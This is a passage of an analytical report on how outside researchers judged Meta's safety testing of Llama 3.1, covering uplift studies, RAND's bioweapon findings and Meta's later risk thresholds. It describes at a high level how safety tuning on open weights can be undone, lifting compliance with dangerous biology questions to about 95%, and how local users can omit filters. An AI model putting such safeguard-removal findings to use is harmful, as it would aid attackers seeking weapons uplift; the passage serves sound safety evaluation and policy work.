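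MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference built from the two safest small open-weight models it tested. "Good" means that a model gave between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference. If the reference gave violating answers to 4% of prompts, a "Good" model could give them to between 2% and 6%. The grade puts the 405B model at an ordinary level of safety for a chatbot, and MLCommons warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe. Like Meta's violation rates, the grade does not measure uplift.

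### Who can leave the filters out

Wan and colleagues direct their advice on phishing and hacking to cloud companies that host Llama for others. These companies can run Llama Guard, record requests and block the harmful ones. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filters out, in which case none of the measured reductions in violations apply.

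## How outside researchers and trackers judged the statements

Three days after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards for AI, published a short critique titled *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). The group credited Meta with testing the model voluntarily but argued that it had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the safety-tuned version, and anyone with the weights can undo that tuning. It noted that researchers had already done this to Llama 2 for about $200.

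The group's proposed law would have required registration and basic testing for Llama 3.1, but not a licence, because its training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Which version Meta tested

The objection is wrong about at least one test, the simulated phishing, for which Wan and colleagues used helpful-only models. But they don't say which version the volunteers used in the hacking study, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't say which version the teams planning chemical and biological attacks used.

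If those teams had a helpful-only model, Meta's result is stronger than its critics assumed, and Meta could have settled the matter by saying so in one sentence. Meta explained its choice of model for the phishing test but not for the other studies, which makes it somewhat more likely that those studies used the ordinary version, though this is only a guess.

An attacker could also go beyond a helpful-only model, since someone with the weights can train it further on a particular subject. Meta doesn't mention giving its planning teams a model with extra training in biology or chemistry. It was reasonable in 2024 to think that Llama 3.1 was too weak to be of much use to terrorists, but this was as much because of the model's limited general ability as because of anything Meta's tests could have revealed.

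### The case for releasing the weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open release in a public letter on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He argued that open models are less likely to cause accidental harm because many people can examine them. He expected large institutions to limit deliberate misuse by running the same models with more computing power than smaller attackers have.

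The argument about scrutiny is convincing when users want their own copy to be safe. Almost everyone who runs Linux has a reason to install a security fix, but a person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to switch to a safer Llama. The argument about computing power applies fairly well to spam and fraud, where defenders such as Meta face attackers directly, but it's much less clear how extra computing power would stop a biological attack.

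Some arguments for openness don't depend on safety. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that policies which concentrate an industry can weaken the supply chain for defence programmes, and raises the question of how regulating commercial AI might affect that supply chain.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides better support for Meta's conclusion. The researchers, from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, reviewed the public evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. They gave little weight to an early study in which students got alarming help from chatbots, because it did not compare chatbots with the internet. Of the three studies that did, RAND's and a 100-person study by OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic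 reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but left out most of the details.

Peppin and colleagues conclude that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access. They add that getting information is only an early step, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

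They also describe the research as immature and its samples as small, which weakens their conclusion. A government considering restrictions on a whole technology can reasonably wait for evidence of harm, but a company about to publish weights it can never recall has less reason to be reassured by a lack of evidence.

### A study that reviewers overlooked

Peppin and colleagues list four uplift studies, and Meta's is not among them, although Meta had published it more than four months earlier.

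FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, overlooked it too. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) write that Meta's public disclosure about its weapons testing consists of "a single vague statement", the blog post's sentence about not detecting a meaningful uplift. That is too harsh, because the Llama 3 paper, which they cite, describes the teams, the time limit, the scoring and the conclusion. Four months later, they repeated the criticism in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a plain-language version of their review.

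But they are right that Meta's account leaves out important details. If two groups of specialists could miss the study while looking for this kind of evidence, an ordinary reader of the July model card had little chance of finding it.

Bowen and colleagues want companies to test each model both before and after adding safety measures. The first test shows how much harm the model could help with, and the second shows how well the safety measures work. Their review found that few companies reported both.

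| Model | Tested before safety measures | Tested after safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, with a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Yes |
| Meta Llama 3.1 (weapons) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba Qwen | Not reported | Brief test of refusals |
| DeepSeek | Not reported | Not reported |

If a model stays on a company's servers, reliable refusals can make up for dangerous abilities, provided that nobody steals the weights or gets around the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the test done before safety measures are added matters far more. If that test reveals dangerous abilities, Bowen and colleagues consider open release clearly unsafe, however well the finished model refuses harmful requests.

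They also accuse Meta of inconsistency in its cyber tests, because models that Meta described as having no guardrails still refused requests. This looks like a confusion over terms, since Wan and colleagues use "guardrails" for the separate filters. A model without guardrails still has its own safety fine-tuning.

### Llama without its safeguards

FAR.AI then ran the kind of comparison it had asked companies for. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested five instruction-tuned Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The 8B and 405B models came from Llama 3.1, and the other three from the later Llama 3.2 and 3.3.

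Dombrowski and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology that are harmless in themselves but require knowledge related to weapons. They also measured compliance, the share of 283 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons that a model answered instead of refusing. They multiplied the two to get what they call effective dangerous capability.

Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the 405B model. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with the dangerous questions from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

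At 95% compliance, a model with 55% accuracy would score 0.52 (0.95 × 0.55) and one with 85% accuracy would score 0.81. With the safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, since it complied more often even in its original form.

This supports the Center for AI Policy's objection. If a tester sees only the safety-tuned models, a small model with little knowledge and a large one with much more look almost equally safe. Meta's fine-tuning made the models less likely to answer dangerous questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

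However, the scores don't measure how much Llama would help an attacker. The study had no human participants and didn't compare the models' help with what people could find on the internet. The calculation also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge could overstate its abilities. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25 by guessing on the four-option questions, several times as high as most of the original models. Some of the altered models also did noticeably worse on harmless trivia questions, though others did almost as well as before.

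Llama 3.1 looked much weaker in another set of tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models with human experts on finding and fixing problems in laboratory protocols. The 405B model scored below the experts on all seven measures. Its scores ranged from 7.3 to 45.4, compared with 38.4 to 85.0 for the experts.

But the 8B model beat the 405B model on five of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's finding that knowledge grows with size. The larger model may have scored lower partly because it declined to answer more often. Either way, these results are weak evidence of what it could do without safeguards.

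### RAND's conclusion about the same model

In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey reached almost the opposite conclusion from Meta about Llama 3.1 405B. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they questioned it, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a sensitive virology task, recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged that all three models could guide a user through it accurately. In the final version, which RAND published that December, they conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

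They think AI companies underestimate the risk for two reasons. The companies assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. The usual tests also overlook how much a model might help people who already have some skill.

Brent and McKelvey challenge the first assumption with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal scientific training. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, he learned mainly from online sources and repeatedly had to solve problems that his instructions did not cover. Brent and McKelvey argue that such practical skill consists of smaller abilities, such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and that a language model can explain each in words.

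Meta's result and RAND's can both be correct, because RAND's is about whether the model's guidance is accurate, while Meta's is about uplift, meaning how much the model helps beyond what people could find without it. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 questions. If a model answers 90 correctly, its guidance is good, but its uplift is tiny if a patient person with a search engine could find 88 of the answers.

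The Norwegian case fits Meta's position quite well. The man succeeded with the internet more than ten years before these models existed. The case is good evidence that a lack of training does not stop a determined person, but it also suggests that the internet is already a strong source of help. It can't show how much more help a language model would add.

Guidance can also be accurate without being usable by a novice. Brent and McKelvey knew enough to judge the answers, and people with that knowledge usually know what to ask. The novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had more trouble, even with newer models than the three in the RAND paper. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource,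 and by the end of the trial the AI group was less confident that the models had helped.

The trial does not fully answer Brent and McKelvey, though. It did not include Llama, and participants with AI got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Participants were mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, so the trial does not settle Brent and McKelvey's second complaint, about people who already have some skill. Meta's study included moderately skilled teams, but Meta does not report a separate result for them.

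The RAND paper is good evidence that Llama 3.1 could give useful answers on a dangerous subject, but weak evidence that it made attackers more capable than they would have been without it.

### Ratings and later thresholds

The best-known ratings of AI companies contain little about these statements. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Meta on Llama 2 in May 2024 and on Llama 4 in late 2025, skipping the Llama 3 family. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Meta an F in December 2024, the lowest grade among six companies, but that grade covers Meta's whole approach to safety. The index's late-2025 edition also concerns Llama 4.

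Meta published its first policy on severe risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, about seven months after Llama 3.1. Some AI companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, well before Llama 3, and sixteen companies committed to doing so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among twelve companies that have published one.

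In the framework, Meta defines its risk levels by uplift, which it did not do in either 2024 model card. A model is high-risk if it would give significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack, and Meta says it will not release such a model unless it first reduces the risk. A model is critical-risk if it would uniquely enable such an attack, in which case Meta stops development. Meta's later Advanced AI Scaling Framework also sets its thresholds by uplift.

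The word "significant" still leaves Meta a lot of discretion, but outsiders can at least argue about whether the evidence for a release meets a published threshold. Meta had not published one for Llama 3.1.

Meta's reporting on biology has improved as well. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes 300 multiple-choice questions that Meta developed with outside experts about laboratory work with dangerous bacteria, viruses and toxins. The questions cover practical skill and how to troubleshoot failed experiments, the kinds of knowledge at issue in the RAND paper. Meta publishes the model's accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, which it did not do for the 2024 planning study.

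For these questions, however, Meta compares its model with other open models instead of the internet. It reports that the Code World Model did no better than similarly capable open models. This is useful to know because an attacker could download one of those instead. But if each developer only has to match existing open models, a series of small improvements could make open models much more dangerous without any single release failing the test.
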